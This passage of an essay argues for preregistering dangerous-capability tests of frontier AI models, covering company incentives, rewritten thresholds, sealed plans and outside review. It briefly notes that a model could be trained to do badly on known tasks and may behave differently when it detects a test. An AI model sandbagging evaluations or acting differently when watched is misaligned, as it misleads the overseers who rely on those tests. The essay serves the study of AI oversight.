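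### The reward still depends on the result

A binding decision criterion may even strengthen the motive. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause if a model crossed certain capability thresholds before strong enough safeguards were ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He says he felt this pressure himself, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He led the policy's rewrite, so his account also supports a change he wanted.

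A company could give in to such pressure without breaking any rule in the earlier hacking plan. It could assign weaker engineers to the elicitation. If their prompts and tools lowered a model's success rate from the 20% threshold to 15%, the model's chance of passing would rise from about 4% to about 55%.

One remedy is to have an outside evaluator do both the elicitation and the test, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result. But an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which addresses part of this problem, the outsiders who review the company's risk reports may not have a financial interest in it and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Developers could go further by paying into a common fund that a public body uses to pay evaluators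 it assigns, so that no developer could drop an evaluator for finding a dangerous ability.

Outside reviews of AI companies do not currently come with a registered report's commitment to publish whatever the result. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw unpublished evidence and criticised the company's reasoning in detail. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication, a right that would let a journal editor suppress any null result. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

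The review also shows where a fixed plan would have helped. Claude had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five people initially chose a different answer. Anthropic went back to those five to clarify their answers, but not to the people whose answers implied less risk. Four of the five then changed their answer to "unlikely", and the fifth never answered the question directly.

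METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard. But following up on just the worrying answers can only make a model look safer. A registered plan could have required the same follow-up for all 16, and a reviewer could have asked for an answer such as "below 1%". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report of such automation in the months since release, which nobody can know when deciding whether to release a model.

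Someone else could also make the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic also writes there that third parties should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments across the industry. A regulator has no model to sell, though it might be too cautious or come under political pressure to help its country's companies.

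Karnofsky prefers to lower the stakes. He argues that a company can describe its risks more honestly if it has not promised to punish itself for reaching certain conclusions. In one way this is closer to in-principle acceptance, since the developer can report a bad result without losing the release. But the result then protects no one unless the developer chooses to act on it. Similarly, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, expect that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would cause much less public alarm than a pause would.

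One compromise is to attach consequences that a developer can bear. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky believes the old policy led the company to defend its models against misuse better than it otherwise would have. The policy's later requirements, which might have meant stopping development for years, produced the pressure he describes. This is one insider's view of one company, but it suggests that a plan with several graded responses would hold up better than one with a single threshold and ruinous consequences.

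### Developers can rewrite their own criteria

A psychologist needs an editor's permission to change the approved plan for a registered report, whereas AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve developers and found that all twelve allow for updates, while nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Some also contain escape clauses. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause at the time.

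Several changes came shortly before a release. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model. The old version covered theft by most insiders, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said it did this because the main danger came from many users getting around the model's safeguards, and the few employees able to steal the model hardly affected the risk.

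Critics replied that a last-minute change gives outsiders no time to object, and asked whether the company could have met the old standard. There is no public proof that it could not, but Karnofsky later wrote that stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model would have been unrealistic in the time available, which suggests the question was fair.

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in February 2026 was about interpretation. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as a precaution as its first model rated High in hacking, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project then accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its framework required at that level. These were meant to stop a model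 from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. It also questioned OpenAI's claim about the model's independence, which rested on indirect tests and staff judgement because OpenAI has no definitive test of that ability.

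California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Whoever is right about the wording, an outside reviewer who read a plan before the test could have asked whether one condition was enough or both were necessary.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. On 24 February it made the largest change by dropping that threshold, along with the implied promise to pause. It has since reworded the remaining threshold twice.

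| Date | What counts as crossing Anthropic's threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Fully automating an entry-level remote researcher's work; a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress |
| February 2026 | Only the higher one: fitting two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year |
| April 2026 | The doubling must be in the progress of AI abilities, not in researchers' productivity |
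| July 2026 | A speed-up that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes does not count |

The July change matters if AI tools keep AI progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. The tools would have doubled the speed of progress, but the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which would not be happening in this case. It also now counts a model as crossing the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. These positions are reasonable, but "not crossed" in late 2026 does not mean the same thing as it did in 2025.

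In May 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, says the old threshold was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one is about whether a model could replace world-leading specialists, which sounds harder to reach. ConductAtlas found the change in the safety report for another new model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notes that Anthropic calls it a clarification.

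When Anthropic (2026) announced the February rewrite, it said that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It also argued that some safeguards might be impossible without collective action. The policy warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to think that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

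The difficult ruling on Opus 4.6 probably did not prompt the rewrite, although the timing looks bad, since Karnofsky says he had been pushing for it for about a year. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. It could help to apply a looser threshold only to models whose testing had not begun, and to have the developer report each result for the next few models under both the old and new wording. If the change only clarified the policy, the two results would nearly always agree.

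Developers would also have to give notice before changing their rules. Anthropic logs every change and publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. If developers had to wait 60 days before loosening a rule, critics would have time to respond, while stricter rules could apply at once. A company could still choose a lax threshold at the start, so someone outside it has to review the plan.

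### Models and tests change quickly

Anthropic's first policy relied on evaluations specified in advance, but the company dropped them in October 2024. It said that such tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) described a set of research tasks that METR had designed to take a skilled person eight hours. Models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours, and he expected even tasks this hard to become too easy soon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biology, but such trials take so long that stronger models are released before the results arrive.

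These are good arguments against a plan that lasts for years. A developer could instead register a new plan for each model a few weeks before testing, and amend it freely until the first result arrives. After that, it would have to date and explain every amendment, and report the conclusion the original plan would have led to. The plan could also name a harder test to use if the model solves nearly everything. Anthropic could have registered its staff survey as the fallback, and reviewers would have had time to improve the questions.

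Testers should still look for abilities that nobody expected. Researchers who write registered reports can explore their data as long as they label the results as exploratory, and AI testers could do the same. Exploratory results could be used to delay a release, but never to clear a model that had failed the planned test.

The drawback of this rule is extra false alarms. If testers run ten unplanned tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. They can then repeat the test that raised the alarm, using new tasks, while the release is on hold. Only about 2.5% of false alarms would recur in the repeat.

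The same asymmetry applies to slow studies. If a laboratory trial shows that last year's model gives dangerous help, the developer should assume that its stronger successor does too, but a reassuring result for the old model is only weak evidence that the new one is safe.

### Publishing the plan could spoil the test

A psychologist can usually publish her plan without affecting her volunteers, who are unlikely to read it. But a published plan for testing an AI model may end up in the model's training data, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. A public list of hacking tasks could inflate the model's score this way. The developer could also train the model, deliberately or not, to do badly on exactly those tasks. Some details of tests for weapons knowledge are also too dangerous to publish.

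The usual answer is sealed registration, in which the developer gives the full plan to a trusted third party and publishes only the plan's purpose, its decision criterion and a digital fingerprint of the file.

The fingerprint can show that nobody has altered the plan, but not how many other plans the company sealed. Suppose a developer registers ten plans, each with its own random sample of tasks, and later reveals only one that the model passed. A model exactly at the threshold has a 4% chance of passing each test, so the chance that it passes at least one is

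1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34.

The third party therefore has to number the plans and announce how many exist for each model. It also has to read them, since a sealed plan can be as vague as a public one.

Anthropic's rules for its risk reports offer a partial model. When the company publishes a shortened report, it must disclose that it removed material. At least 200 employees receive the full version, and outside reviewers, when there are any, see almost everything. The reviewers then say publicly whether the missing material affects any disagreement they have with the company. But Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the cuts are large enough to stop readers from judging the conclusions. A trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review.

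If developers seal a plan, its few reviewers will miss flaws that a larger public might have spotted. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing the harmless parts immediately and the old tasks after retiring them. Secrecy also cannot make a test realistic, and models may behave differently when they detect a test.

### A pass can mislead

A low score shows only that these testers, with these tools, did not bring out a dangerous ability. A company may make its model sound safer by announcing that it passed a registered test. Painter warns that company reports can blur two kinds of testing. In one, testers explore what a model can do. In the other, they give it increasingly hard tasks until it fails, then claim to have found the limit of its ability. Only the second kind supports a claim that the model is safe because it is incapable.

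Often the evidence doesn't establish whether the risk is low or high. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. A plan with only "pass" and "fail" would force a confident answer from such evidence. A better plan has a third outcome, "undecided", and the developer states in advance what it will do if that outcome occurs. The worked hacking plan did this for its middle range of scores.

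The plan should also require a model that passed to be tested again as soon as anyone shows a larger improvement in its success rate than the plan allowed for. Suppose a model solves 26 of the 200 tasks in the worked plan, or 13%. The plan allows for outsiders raising that rate by half, to 19.5%, which is well below the dangerous level of 30%. But if new tools multiply the rate by 2.5, it reaches 32.5%, and the model is now dangerous even though it passed honestly.

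More testing cannot help if the threshold is in the wrong place. METR objected that Anthropic had used full automation of research as its threshold. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, so a correct finding of "not fully automated" would offer little reassurance. METR raised this after Anthropic had released the model, but a reviewer of a registered plan could have raised it before the test.

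This objection applies to all testing for dangerous abilities, because developers without a registered plan also rely on low scores. Registration adds the risk that readers may treat the plan as a guarantee. Reports should state which threats the plan covered and how much improvement in tools it allowed for.

### What would count as success

In psychology, the fall in positive results from 96% to 44% under registered reports suggested that the format had removed some bias. The same measure would be useless for AI, where a positive result would be the discovery of a dangerous ability. The rate of such discoveries depends mostly on how capable the models are, and a developer could also lower that rate by testing badly.

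A better measure is how openly developers report departures from their plans. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy over the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tasks, left out basic elicitation techniques in some tests, and failed to design one set of tests around the safety margin it had promised. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

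This is useful evidence that a developer will disclose such things, but the company chose what to list and assessed its own mistakes. A raw count of reported departures would also be misleading, since a careless developer that reports nothing would score best. An outside auditor should compare each plan with what happened and calculate the share of departures that the developer had already disclosed. When Claesen and colleagues made this comparison for preregistered psychology studies, only one of the 25 studies with departures had disclosed them all. Anthropic now promises a third-party review of its procedures about once a year, which could supply such a figure for AI.

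Independent retests are another measure, since outsiders who repeat a test with their own elicitation should usually reach the same side of the threshold. The UK institute's hacking test in December 2026 supported OpenAI's earlier Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. But neither group repeated a registered test, and two agreements are far too few to estimate an error rate. If one rating in ten were wrong, outsiders would need to retest 29 models to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

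The most important measure is how many crossed thresholds a developer would find with a registered plan but miss with its usual process. A developer could measure this by having two teams assess each new model, one in the usual way and one under a registered plan, with neither seeing the other's result until both had filed their conclusions. Independent evaluators would then retest every model on which the teams disagreed, because an extra alarm might be false. No developer appears to have published such a comparison, so there is no direct evidence yet that registration would help companies find dangerous abilities they now miss.
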